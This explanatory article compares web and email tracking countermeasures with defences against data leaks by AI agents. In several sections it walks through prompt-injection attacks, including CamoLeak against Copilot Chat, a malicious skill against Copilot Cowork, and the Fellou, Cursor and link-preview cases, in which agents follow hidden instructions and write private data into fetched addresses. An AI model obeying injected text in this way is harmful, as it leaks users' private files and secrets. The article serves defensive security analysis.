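# What web tracking countermeasures teach about data leaks through resources that AI agents fetch

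## How loading a resource gives data away

Web pages, emails and chat windows show many items from other computers, such as photographs, logos, fonts and link previews. To show one, software must first request it from the server that holds it, and the request contains the item's full address. An item that software requests without a click by the user is called an automatically loaded resource. In the 1990s, advertisers began using these resources to track who was reading what. Makers of browsers, email programs and privacy tools responded with countermeasures that block the requests, reroute them or remove information from them.

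The same mechanism can leak private data from AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a fetch tool (which retrieves the text at a given address) or a code sandbox (an isolated computer in which the model can run programs). Many agents can also read their user's email, files or earlier conversations. If an attacker gets an agent to write some of that material into an address, and any software then loads the address, the server at that address receives the material. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The contents of a single request explain why some defences against tracking also work against exfiltration while others do little to prevent it.

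### One request for one image

Suppose a recipe page at `https://example.com/recipes/soup` includes a picture whose address is `https://images.example.net/pot.png?page=soup`. To load the picture, the browser connects to the server at the host `images.example.net` and sends it the path `/pot.png` and the query `page=soup`, without interpreting or changing either. The server may use the query to choose a picture or ignore it, but either way it has received the word "soup" and has probably logged it.

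In *The Web Bug FAQ*, the security specialist Richard M. Smith (1999) lists six items that reach the server, including the address. Most of the other five reveal less today than they did then.

| What reaches the server | In the example | Change since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the image | `pot.png`, with `page=soup` | Little: browsers normally send it in full |
| Time | The moment the page loads | None |
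| Network (IP) address | The reader's, or that of a proxy in between | Some services now put a proxy in between |
| Type of browser | Name and version | Some browsers give fine detail only on request |
| Cookie | An identifier from an earlier visit, if there is one | Several browsers restrict it |
| Page that contains the image | `https://example.com/` | Browsers used to send the full address of the page |

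A cookie is a short text that a server gives the browser to store and that the browser attaches to later requests to the same server. Whether the image request carries one depends on the browser. Brave, Firefox and Safari restrict cookies from third parties (servers other than the one the user chose to visit), according to Web Almanac (2025), a yearly survey of web technology, while Google dropped its plan to block them in Chrome. The browser can also send the address of the page that contains the image, in a header called Referer (a misspelling of "referrer"). Nalpas explains in *Referer and Referrer-Policy best practices* that a full page address in this header can expose private or identifying details to an outside server. By October 2021, Chrome, Firefox and Edge shortened the address to the site's name by default when the request went to a different site, and Safari did much the same.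 W3C's *Referrer Policy*, the draft standard for the header, has the same default.

So `images.example.net` no longer receives the soup page's address through the Referer header. It still receives the word "soup", because the recipe page's author put it in the picture's own address, which referrer policies don't change.

Encryption does not help either. HTTPS keeps eavesdroppers from reading the address, but the server that receives the request can still read it. *Information exposure through query strings in url*, a page from the web security project OWASP, lists places where values in an address are exposed even over HTTPS, including server logs, browser history and the browser's cache. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web requests, describes addresses as "intended to be shared, not secured" and advises against putting anything sensitive in them. That advice works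 for people who design websites in good faith, but it offers no protection when the person who decides what goes into the address wants to leak the data.

### Tracking pixels

A tracking pixel is a tiny or invisible remote image that, when loaded, signals to a server that someone has opened a page or an email. In *Internet Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Trackers*, Lerner, Simpson and colleagues (2016) searched the Internet Archive's old web pages to find out when tracking began. The earliest cookie-based tracker they found dates from 1996, when digital.net loaded a resource from microsoft.com.

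When Smith wrote in November 1999, the advertising companies DoubleClick and MatchLogic were tracking visits to the home page of the finance site Quicken through two one-pixel images. Marketers also put such images in email to see whether and when recipients read their messages, and they removed people who never read them from their mailing lists. One such image, in junk mail that Smith received, already had Smith's email address in its URL.

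Smith saw no good way to remove the tracking pixels, because they looked just like the invisible images web designers used to line up text. Around the same time, ITPro Today's *Your Web Browser is Bugged* pointed out that nearly everyone let their browser load images, so a company that tracked by image was very hard to stop. Smith's best advice was to turn off cookies. This makes the reader harder to recognise, but the browser still sends the request with everything in its address. Much of the later privacy engineering has the same limitation.

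*Invisible Pixels Are Dead, Long Live Invisible Pixels!* (2018) recounts that the industry preferred the name "clear GIF" and later "web beacon". By then pages were also loading fonts, scripts and style sheets from outside hosts, which cause the same kind of request as a picture. Lerner and colleagues found that the share of the 500 most popular sites contacting at least five third parties rose from about 5% in the early 2000s to nearly 40% in 2016. The archive they used misses some of the outside content on old pages, so the true numbers may well have been higher. Web Almanac's *Privacy* chapter reports that in 2025 three quarters of web pages had at least one tracker, and Google was present on 61%.

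### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Attackers usually use prompt injection to make an agent write its user's mail into the address of a stranger's image. A prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Both attacks depend on mixing trusted and untrusted text.

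Mixing instructions with data is part of how language models work. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence, which the model then continues. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) states that there is no "reliable mechanism to preserve the boundary between instructions and data". The model may therefore follow a sentence on the page that reads like an order.

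An attacker can target an agent without touching the conversation by placing text where the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, an email, a shared document or a database record, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the person at the keyboard is the victim. The survey cites benchmarks in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models, and tests of coding agents in which they succeeded 50–80% of the time. Researchers built these scenarios in order to attack them, so the results show that the weakness is common among models but don't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

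Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for telling when an injection can turn into theft. An agent is in danger when it combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written, and
- the ability to communicate externally, in some way that could carry the data out.

Users can easily combine all three by accident. A tool that reads email supplies both the private data and the untrusted content, since anyone can send the user a message. Anything that makes a web request supplies the third. Willison is especially worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into language models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole combination.

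Removing an agent's private data, its access to outside content or its way of sending data out is enough to prevent the theft. But an agent without private data is of little use as an assistant, and one that reads nothing from outside cannot browse or handle mail. In September 2025 Willison judged that the way out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. His 2025 essay lists fourteen reports of the problem between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iOS app. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data left.

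Microsoft (2025) gives a more technical reason for blocking data from leaving. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. At the time, nobody knew how to detect injected instructions deterministically. But a program can block every image from an unknown host, whatever text the model has processed. Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and designs its products to block the known ways for data to leave.

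### How an agent causes a request

In the simplest case, a model can leak data without a network tool. Chat products commonly let the model format its answers in markdown, a plain-text notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. When an answer contains a markdown image, the chat window converts it to an ordinary web image, and the user's browser immediately sends a request for it. A markdown link works similarly, but the user has to click it.

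Programs other than the chat window can also render what an agent writes. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. The approval rule presumably exempted these messages because they look harmless, but they could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the mail. A filter on images in the chat window would have missed these, so the fix has to go into the approval rule or the program that displays the mail.

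Agents also open pages themselves. The web agents described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* include browsers that navigate and click for their user, chatbot search features, and small custom programs that watch a page for changes. Each visit sends the page's address to its server, and a full browser then loads the page's images and scripts too. An agent that works inside the user's browser may also be logged in to the user's accounts. In October 2025, the security team at Brave, a browser maker, tested Fellou, a browser with a built-in agent. The agent was told only to go to a certain page. It followed instructions it read there, opened the user's Gmail and leaked private data from it through the address of another page. Willison, who reported the test, could not tell from Brave's account whether Fellou's makers had fixed the flaw.

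Tool calls are the broadest route. A fetch tool makes web requests by design, and code in a sandbox can make them too if the sandbox has a network connection. Tools that send messages or write to a public code repository can carry data out without hiding it in an address. Microsoft adds that an observer may learn something from the fact that a call took place. In August 2025 the security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack of this kind on Cursor, a code editor with an agent. The company in the scenario automatically turned support emails into tickets, so an outsider could put text in front of the agent by emailing customer support. In some runs the agent sent an access token to an outside site. Cursor called it a known issue and recommended that users review each tool server before installing it, so protection depends on the user's judgement.

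On all these routes, the user may see nothing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the request can happen in the background while the visible answer contains nothing sensitive. But the requests start from different machines, which matters for defence because a restriction on what the chat page may load applies to the user's browser and does not affect a fetch tool that runs in the provider's data centre.

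### Trackers and attackers want different things

Lerner and colleagues define web tracking as the re-identification of users across sites, and this is what tracking companies sell. A single page view is almost useless for re-identification, so browser makers have long worked to restrict cookies and trim the Referer header. An attacker who targets an agent usually wants the content of one conversation or one mailbox, and may already know whose it is. Email image proxies, which fetch remote images on the reader's behalf, are good at hiding who sent a request, but if the requested address contains the text of an email, the attacker still gets that text.

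Trackers are also mostly identifiable businesses. DoubleClick faced four privacy lawsuits after it bought the consumer-data firm Abacus Direct in November 1999, ITPro Today reported. Today some browsers send sites a request, called Global Privacy Control, not to sell the user's data. The browser cannot enforce it, but California law requires companies to respect it, as the Web Almanac chapter notes. Lawsuits and opt-out requests are of little use against an anonymous thief, so these protections don't carry over to data theft through AI agents.

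The most important difference for design between tracking pixels and agent leaks is who composes the address. When the author of a page or email fixes a pixel's address in advance, it can include only what the author already knows, such as the recipient's email address in Smith's junk mail. A script on the page can build an address from what it finds there, but browsers keep sites apart, so a script on a recipe page cannot read the visitor's mailbox. An agent with access to both the page and the mailbox has no such separation between them, so it can compose an address containing facts that the attacker never had.

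Tools can usefully list trackers by address because the same few hosts appear on a large share of the web. *Invisible Pixels Are Dead, Long Live Invisible Pixels!* classified one-pixel tracking images with high accuracy from limited data. An attacker can avoid such lists by using a host that nobody has seen before and abandoning it afterwards. However, an address that an agent has just made up from private data is unlikely to exist anywhere else, and OpenAI's check on whether an address was already public relies on this.

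Finally, blocking most requests is less effective against data theft than against tracking, because a tracker needs many requests to build a profile. If a blocker stops nine tracking requests in ten, the advertiser gets a patchy profile and the user is clearly better off. With an agent, one successful request may be enough for a thief, since a password-reset link or an access token fits easily into a single address. Willison holds that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1% until they find it. This argument is most convincing when the attacker has picked a target and can easily try again. When injected text is on a public page for any agent to read, a filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 does protect most of the people who would otherwise have lost something, though none of them can be sure of being protected.

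## Remote images in email and on GitHub: blocking and proxying

An email program can refuse to load the remote images in a message, have another computer load them, or load them at a time that reveals nothing about the reader. A few companies mostly decide which of these happens. According to *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), Apple Mail, Gmail and Outlook account for 95% of the email opens tracked by Litmus, which makes email marketing software. The figure probably leaves out many people who block images, because trackers normally count an email as opened when an image in it loads.

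### Blocking images by default

An email program that blocks remote images shows a message without them until the reader presses a button. The program requests no images before then, so the sender doesn't learn when or where the reader opened the message, and nothing in the images' addresses reaches a server. If the reader loads the images, the sender learns everything that an ordinary image request reveals.

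Gmail used to ask before showing images, and the stated reason was security more than tracking. Rae-Grant (2013) wrote in *Images Now Showing*, a post on Gmail's official blog, that unknown senders might use images to compromise the reader's computer or phone. By 2009, Gmail had already begun showing images from certain senders automatically, and Google (2009) told users how to turn this off for one sender or for everyone.

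Other programs also made exceptions depending on who sent the mail. In *I never signed up for this!*, Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018) tested 16 email programs and webmail sites by sending each a message containing an image at a unique address and recording what reached their server. Five blocked images by default: Yahoo Mail, Outlook Web App, Zimbra, Outlook 2016 and Thunderbird. Eight blocked them only in messages they classed as spam, and the remaining three, Sina's webmail and Gmail's two phone apps, did not block them. Spam filters let through the newsletters people have signed up for, and those contained many trackers.

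### What newsletters sent to third parties

Englehardt and colleagues measured how often opening an email leaks the recipient's address. Their crawler visited 15,700 websites, looked for mailing-list forms and filled them in with a different email address for each site. They received 12,618 emails from 902 senders. They then opened every email twice in a simulated webmail program, which removed scripts and the Referer header but loaded everything else in the message. They searched the resulting requests for the recipient's email address, in plain text or in one of many scrambled forms.

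They found that 85% of the emails loaded something from a third party, and 70% loaded something that matched tracker blocklists. In 29% of the emails, at least one third party received the recipient's email address. They classified 62% of these leaks as intentional, mostly because the sender had put the email address in an image's URL. In one *Washington Examiner* newsletter, a single tracking pixel with the recipient's email address in its URL set off twelve redirects (replies that send the requester to another URL), several of them through other advertising companies.

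An email could contact new companies when it was opened again. About 21% of the emails loaded something on the second viewing that they had not loaded on the first, although the message had not changed. The server behind an image can answer each request differently, so reading an email's code is not enough to list every company it will contact.

These figures are old and come only from mailing lists, mostly those of popular, shopping and news websites. The researchers did not claim that they described a typical mailbox. More recent evidence suggests that the use of tracking images in email has spread. *On Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026), a recommendation from CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes significant growth in recent years and a rising number of complaints. CNIL requires consent for most tracking of who opens which emails, but exempts senders who track opens only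 to remove inactive recipients from their lists. In principle, these senders should keep only the date of each recipient's last opening. CNIL also notes that a tracking image's address usually contains parameters specific to the recipient or the context.

### Gmail's image proxy

In December 2013 Gmail began showing images automatically instead of asking first, and loaded them through Google's own servers. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail deploys image proxy servers* (2013), an article for bulk email senders, Gmail rewrote the image links in each message, apparently during delivery, to point to a Google server and include the image's original address. When the reader opened the message, the browser requested the image from Google, and Google requested it from the original host.

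The host therefore sees a request from Google. According to Google's current help page, *Turn images on or off in Gmail*, senders cannot use images to learn about the reader's computer or location, or to set or read cookies. They may still find out that someone opened the email. As Word to the Wise explains, marketers give each recipient a uniquely named image, so the first request for it shows which recipient's email contained it, even though the request comes from Google.

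The change reduced privacy for readers who had never pressed the button to display images, because senders could now usually tell when these readers opened a message. Rae-Grant presented the proxy as a gain in safety and convenience. Gmail kept a setting to ask before displaying images, and it stayed on for people who had already chosen it.

Englehardt and colleagues also noted that a proxy does not stop the recipient's email address from reaching a third party when the sender has written it into the image's URL, and that it makes this leak harder for the reader's own software to prevent. The browser requests the proxied images from Google, so a tracker blocker cannot easily tell a tracking pixel from a photograph. The proxy can also break legitimate images. Google's servers cannot reach images on a company's internal network, so Google lets administrators list URLs that bypass the proxy.

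### Apple's Mail Privacy Protection

Apple tried to hide the time of reading as well. When Apple announced the feature, MacRumors' *Apple Putting a Stop to Email Tracking Pixels With Mail Privacy Protection* (2021) reported that, for users who turn it on, it downloads remote content in the background when an email arrives, whether or not they open it. A request for the tracking pixel then no longer shows that anyone has read the email.

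The requests go through two relays run by different organisations. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the first operator knows the user's network address but not what the email loads, while the second knows what it loads but not the address. Neither can therefore link a reader to a newsletter. Gmail's proxy has no such separation, though Google already holds its users' mail.

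The feature quickly reduced the value of open tracking. Forrester's *Understand Apple's Mail Privacy Protection Ahead Of The Holiday Season*, a consultancy's advice to marketers, reported that around 90% of Apple Mail users had opted in. It also cited Litmus data showing that protected users had made up more than half of all opens since February 2022. Some of those opens are emails that nobody read. Litmus' *What exactly is email client market share and why is it important?* (2026) reports market shares for February 2026 based on more than 1.1 billion opens, but does not count opens under Apple's protection as reliable. Researchers lost information too. In the phishing study *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), the team could not tell whether Apple Mail users had read a message on a phone, a tablet or a computer, because all of them identified themselves in the same way.

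An independent test casts doubt on whether Apple's Protect Mail Activity always hides when someone opens an email. In *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work*, Cardwell tried the feature on two iPhones and found that images did not load in advance, even after hours, but only when Cardwell opened the email. The requests still went through Apple's proxy, which hid the network address. Cardwell reported this to Apple in early 2025, and Apple closed the case, saying the feature worked as expected. The cause might be how these phones connected to the mail server, or something specific to the UK, and Cardwell doesn't know whether other users are affected. Two phones are too few to show that the feature generally fails, but people who need to hide when they read their mail would do better to follow Cardwell's advice to turn it off and block all remote content.

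Apple Mail blocks remote images when it cannot load them privately. This can happen when the user has a virtual private network, which routes the device's traffic through another company's servers. According to Apple's *If you see 'Unable to load remote content privately' at the top*, Mail then shows a warning and loads the content only if the user taps a button.

### Neither measure changes the address

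The table shows what reaches the server that holds an image. It assumes that each feature works as its maker describes.

| Measure | Reader's network address and cookies | Time of reading | Contents of the image's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Network address, and often cookies | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking by default | Only if the reader loads the images | Only if the reader loads the images | Only if the reader loads the images |
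| Gmail's proxy | No | Usually, at least for the first opening | Yes |
| Apple's background loading | No | No | Yes |

A proxy has to pass on the image's address because the host uses it to find the picture, and loading the image early doesn't change the address. A newsletter's sender, who wrote the address, mainly wants to know whether a particular recipient has opened the message, and Apple's feature hides that.

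Neither measure protects private data that an agent has written into an address. Background loading could increase the risk, because the data would leave whether or not the user opened the message. Of the email measures, only blocking prevents this kind of leak, and only until the images load.

### GitHub's signed addresses

GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss code, runs an image proxy called Camo, which has an extra check. Projects on GitHub usually have an introductory page called a README, which often contains images from other sites. When GitHub processes the page, it replaces each outside image address with one that points to Camo.

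The new address includes a cryptographic signature, a code that GitHub computes from the original address and a secret key. According to SecurityWeek, when a browser requests the image, the proxy checks the signature and fetches the image only if the signature is valid. Anyone who changes the original address, even by one character, would need the secret key to compute a matching signature.

This addresses the weakness in Gmail's proxy. If an agent makes up an address containing private data, the address has no valid signature, so Camo won't fetch it. The agent can't simply bypass the proxy, because GitHub also uses a Content Security Policy, a header that lists the sources a browser may load content from for a page. GitHub's policy blocks images from hosts that GitHub doesn't own.

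Copilot Chat, GitHub's AI assistant for questions about code, relied on both controls. It has the same permissions as its user, so it can read that user's private projects, and it also reads text from strangers. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the firm's researchers found a way past the controls in June 2025. The researcher hid a prompt injection in the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), using a type of comment that GitHub does not display. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the hidden instructions.

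GitHub signs image addresses for anyone who submits text containing them, so that ordinary users can put pictures in their pages. A valid signature therefore showed only that GitHub had processed the address, not who had submitted it or why. The researcher had GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, and the private data leaked through which of them Copilot displayed. Checking each address for private data would not have helped, because no address had to contain any.

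In the demonstrations, the researcher obtained a description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project and had Copilot search a user's code for a cloud access key and leak the result. Legit Security rates the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.6 out of 10 on a standard scale. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in a public database, classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard. Its explanation cites proof-of-concept attacks, so the entry isn't evidence that criminals used the flaw.

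To fix CamoLeak, GitHub had stopped showing images in Copilot Chat altogether by 14 August 2025. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by 'CamoLeak' Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* adds that GitHub also blocked the use of Camo to leak users' content. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a narrower fix from June 2024, which followed an earlier leak involving code in the editor VS Code. GitHub then stopped Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted domains. That restriction does not stop CamoLeak, because the images come from GitHub's own proxy, which fetches them from elsewhere.

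Turning images off in Copilot Chat seems a reasonable tradeoff, because the tool mostly explains code and few of its answers need a picture. Signed addresses remain useful on README pages, where a person has chosen the images before the reader arrives and no model rearranges them using the reader's private data. Removing images does not prevent leaks through links, however. Legit Security also showed Copilot producing a link that contained private data, which would leak if the user clicked on it, though the user would have a chance to notice the link first.

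### Link previews in Slack and Telegram

When someone posts a link in a chat app such as Slack, Discord or Telegram, the app can fetch the page without anyone clicking, to show its title and a picture under the message. Programmers call this unfurling. It is convenient when people share news articles with colleagues, who would probably have opened the page anyway.

The same feature can leak private data when an agent posts in the chat. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* (Willison, 2024) describes a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that, after a prompt injection, a chatbot might post a link with private data in its address. The chat app would then fetch that address to make the preview. The agent only needs to be able to write a message, even if it has no fetch tool or permission to browse.

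PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a link preview as the same type of network request that a click would cause. The security firm found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through chat apps, was exposed in its default setup with Telegram. PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and chat app. The site records which preview programs visit it, including Slack's and Telegram's. These programs hide the user's IP address from the site, roughly as Gmail's proxy does, but the site still receives the page's URL and any data in it.

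The fix is to turn off link previews for whatever the agent posts. Rehberger pointed out in 2024 that Slack lets an app do this for each message it sends. OpenClaw has a setting for Telegram, and when PromptArmor changed it and repeated the test, the data no longer reached the test site. In both cases ordinary software enforces the setting, whatever the model writes. Users lose very little, since they can still open the link themselves.

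Deciding who should make the change is harder. The chat company controls the preview, the agent's developer controls the message, and the user may not know that previews involve a request. PromptArmor wants chat companies to let developers set previews for individual chats or channels, so that a channel with an agent can be safe without affecting the others. It also wants agent developers to use the existing settings. A safe default from the developer would help most, because a user who has never heard of the problem won't look for an option in a configuration file.

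### Messages that Copilot Cowork sends to its own user

The flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork affected chat as well as email. The agent could message its own user without approval and include outside images. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Microsoft's documentation states that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, Microsoft's chat app. But users had no setting to make it ask before messaging them.

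In PromptArmor's test, the injection was in a skill, a file of instructions that a user uploads to teach the agent a task. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked Cowork to review the week's work, it collected download links for recent files and put them into the addresses of images in a Teams message. Microsoft 365 can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without logging in. A short image address could therefore expose an entire spreadsheet, so limiting address length would not have been much of a defence.

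The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork had been choosing automatically between two models. When PromptArmor selected the more capable one, Claude Opus 4.7, the attack also worked, and the model gathered more documents. Five trials of one injection are too few to establish a success rate, and PromptArmor sells monitoring for risks like this one. But the result suggests that a company cannot rely on a better model to make up for a missing control on images.

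The user would not easily have noticed either, because Cowork's record of its actions did not show the message's content, even when expanded. Users can also schedule a task like the weekly review to run repeatedly, with nobody watching. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) called preventing this kind of theft the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents.

Blocking images according to the sender is poorly suited to email that an agent sends from the user's account to the same user. Email programs have often decided whether to show images by checking whether a message looks like spam or whether the reader trusts the sender, and this message would presumably pass both checks. The email program would need to detect that an agent wrote the message and treat its images as it treats images from a stranger.

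PromptArmor's report warns about the product's design rather than a specific bug, and its advice is for administrators. They can limit how many files each user can access, because Cowork can read almost anything its user can. They can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites (SharePoint is Microsoft's file-sharing service) or of files with a certain sensitivity label. This prevents the agent from creating download links, but people can then view the files only in a browser and cannot print them or open them in Word or Excel. It also doesn't block the images, so other private text could still leak through their addresses. Removing external images from the messages Cowork writes would prevent the leak more directly, and users would lose far less.

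### Loading only after consent

When people want images in what an agent writes, one compromise is the button that email programs have long used. The program shows a placeholder and requests the image only if the user agrees. In Copilot Cowork's case, this would have prevented the files from leaking when the user opened the message.

How well this works depends on what the user knows when pressing the button. In email, readers can judge by the sender, and many newsletters come from companies they recognise. With an agent, the message comes from the user's own assistant, and a button labelled "Display images" doesn't show that an address contains a download link to a private file. The prompt could show the host and the full address, which would help an attentive user if the address were short and readable. But long addresses full of meaningless characters are normal on the web, and most people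 can't tell a harmless one from one that leaks data.

People also get tired of being asked for permission. Rae-Grant promised Gmail users in 2013 that they would never again have to press "that pesky 'display images below' link", and they would probably dislike a prompt before every image from an agent just as much. It is therefore best to turn off outside images and previews by default in anything an agent writes, and to ask for consent only for the occasional image that matters.

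## Tracker blocklists and the removal of tracking parameters

Most emails remain readable without their outside images, but many web pages stop working without files from other hosts. Browsers and privacy extensions therefore decide about each request separately. They usually check its address against a blocklist of destinations and address patterns, refuse any match, and allow everything else. Some browsers also remove parameters known to identify the user from an address before requesting it. Both methods depend on someone having already noticed the tracker or parameter, so they work much better against advertising companies than against a thief who targets one agent.

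### How a filter list matches a request

The most popular blocklist, EasyList, covers advertising. Its companion EasyPrivacy covers tracking and, according to EasyList's website, "completely removes all forms of tracking from the internet". Ad blockers such as Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin download these lists and check requests against them.

*Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) gives an example of a typical rule, `||betrad.com^$third-party`. The two bars tie the pattern to the start of a host name or of one of its parts, and the caret marks where the name ends. `$third-party` limits the rule to requests from pages on other sites. The rule therefore blocks a script from `c.betrad.com` on a news page, but someone can still visit betrad.com itself. The rule has no condition on the path or query, so it blocks the request whatever data the address contains. This is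 an advantage over an image proxy, which passes the address on.

Some rules match strings, such as `/images/ad/`, anywhere in the address. EasyList also contains rules that only hide parts of a page. The browser normally still fetches the hidden items, so these rules don't protect privacy. Of EasyList's 71,217 rules in February 2019, 47% blocked requests, 44% hid page elements and 9% were exceptions, which allow requests that another rule would block.

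Snyder and colleagues describe the steps most blockers follow. The blocker first lets some requests through without checking the list, including the one for the page the user is opening. It then checks the exceptions, followed by the blocking rules. If nothing matches, it allows the request.

Volunteers maintain the lists. Rick Petnel started EasyList in 2005. According to EasyList's own history, a handful of authors took over after he died in 2009 and merged the project with another popular list, Fanboy's List, in 2013. By the time of Snyder's study, more than 6,000 people had registered on EasyList's forum, but five people had made 77% of the changes to the list. The median time between changes was just over an hour.

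Several browsers have built-in tracker blocking. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 255 papers on web tracking, reports that Firefox and Edge use a list from the company Disconnect, while Brave uses its own list and also analyzes what a script does on the page. Safari combines a blocklist with a machine-learning classifier that runs on the user's device and identifies likely trackers.

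Chrome has no built-in tracker blocklist, so its users rely on extensions. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that extensions used to inspect and cancel requests themselves. Under Manifest V3, Chrome's newer system for extensions, they hand their rules to the browser, which limits the number and complexity of those rules. Extension developers disagree about how much this has weakened blocking in practice. Chrome also still accepts third-party cookies by default. Engadget's *Google will keep third-party tracking cookies on Chrome as they are* reported in 2025 that Google had dropped a planned prompt about them.

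### Unused rules, delay and breakage

To find out how much of EasyList is used, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days. They let every request through and worked out afterwards what the list would have blocked. Over 90% of the blocking and exception rules never matched a request. Most matches came from old, general rules. One from 2010, for addresses containing `.com/ads/`, matched 748,330 times. New rules that matched anything did so about a tenth as often as old ones.

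Lists for particular countries show the same pattern. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir et al., 2025) tested nine of them on 1.8 million pages and found that 93% of the rules went unused. A list designed for one region often blocked more in another region than in its own. The unused rules may still be useful, since crawlers don't log in or shop as people do, and a rarely used rule may block something especially harmful. Both studies suggest that a small number of trackers cause most of the tracking, which is why a list can protect people so well.

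Blocklists cause little delay on a desktop computer. Checking a request against the full EasyList took a median of 0.3 milliseconds in Snyder's tests. Delays were longer on phones. Safari's system for blockers first has to convert the rules into its own format, and converting 40,000 rules took more than seven seconds on an iPhone X.

Snyder and colleagues proposed checking each request against the useful tenth of the rules before sending it and against the rest afterwards. If one of the remaining rules matched, the blocker would move that rule into the first group and stop the next such request. Only 138 requests got through this way on the 10,000 sites, which is negligible when the aim is to block advertisers. But a single request can be enough to steal data, so any check on an agent's requests has to finish before they are sent.

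Blocking a request can also break a page that needs the content it would have loaded. In *PURL* (Munir, Lee and colleagues, 2023), two reviewers used 50 websites with EasyList and EasyPrivacy rules applied. They found serious faults on four sites, including a shop where navigation stopped working, and minor ones on seven. The sample is small, but such faults help explain why list authors write exceptions and hesitate to block hosts that serve both trackers and useful content.

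### Trackers under the visited site's own name

A rule that blocks a tracker's domain fails if the browser requests the tracker under another domain. Site owners can arrange this with a technique called CNAME cloaking. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into network addresses, and a DNS entry called a CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. In an example from *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020), the site `example.com` loads a tracker from `a.example.com`, which is an alias for `metric.tracker.com`. The browser treats the request as one to the site the user is visiting, so a rule for `tracker.com` doesn't match, and restrictions on third-party cookies don't apply.

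9.98% of the 10,000 most popular websites used it, and its use had grown by 21% in 22 months, according to *The CNAME of the Game* (Dimova, Acar and colleagues, 2021), as cited in *SST-GUARD* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2026).

A browser can look up the alias and check both names against its list, and Brave does so for every file a page loads. Safari lets the request through but limits the affected cookies to seven days, which makes tracking harder. Vekaria and colleagues found no defence in Chrome, Edge or Firefox. *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field* (2022) points out that many sites use aliases for content delivery networks, which serve the sites' files for them, so refusing all aliases is impractical.

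Even Brave's check misses trackers that need no alias. In server-side tracking, the browser sends the data to an address the website controls, and a server there forwards it to the tracking company. Google began offering this for Google Analytics, its service for measuring visits, in August 2020. Jazlan and colleagues found it on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites. Most of these sites used a separate subdomain for it, but only about a quarter of those subdomains were CNAME aliases.

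EasyPrivacy still blocked 93.5% of the requests, presumably because most sites had kept Google's usual names and paths. On 166 sites, it blocked none of them. After Jazlan and colleagues reported their findings, EasyPrivacy's maintainers added 26 rules. That was a good result, but it took a research project, and the sites can change their addresses again.

A single rule for `google-analytics.com` used to protect users on every site that loaded the service directly. If each website picks its own address for the service, the blocklist may eventually need a rule per website. Forwarding also limits any check on the user's side, whether the user is a person or an agent, because the browser can verify which host receives a request but not where that host sends the data next.

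### Identifiers in links

Restrictions on third-party cookies have made links more attractive to trackers. When a user clicks a link, the page can add an identifier to the address, and the next site, or a tracker on it, can read and store that identifier. In 2010, Google introduced such an identifier, `gclid`, for ad clicks, and Facebook and Microsoft later added their own.

In redirect tracking, also called bounce tracking, a link leads to the tracker's domain first. The tracker stores or reads a cookie and immediately redirects the browser to the page the user wanted, usually without the user noticing. Because the browser briefly visits the tracker as a first-party site, the rules for third-party cookies don't apply.

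*Measuring UID Smuggling in the Wild* (Randall, Snoeren and colleagues, 2022) studied how often links pass identifiers between sites. Its crawler, CrumbCruncher, started from 10,000 popular websites and followed links and advertisements for up to ten steps. Three browsers posed as different users and clicked the same items at the same time, while a fourth repeated the first user's visits. A value was probably an identifier if it differed between users but stayed the same when the first user returned.

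CrumbCruncher found identifiers passing between sites on 8.11% of 10,814 distinct navigation paths, and redirect tracking without such an identifier on another 2.7%. The crawler was designed to favor links to other sites and to click on advertisements, so the share for an ordinary person's clicks may well be lower. Of 27 hosts that seemed to do nothing but redirect, 11 were missing from Disconnect's list, which Firefox used to protect against such redirects.

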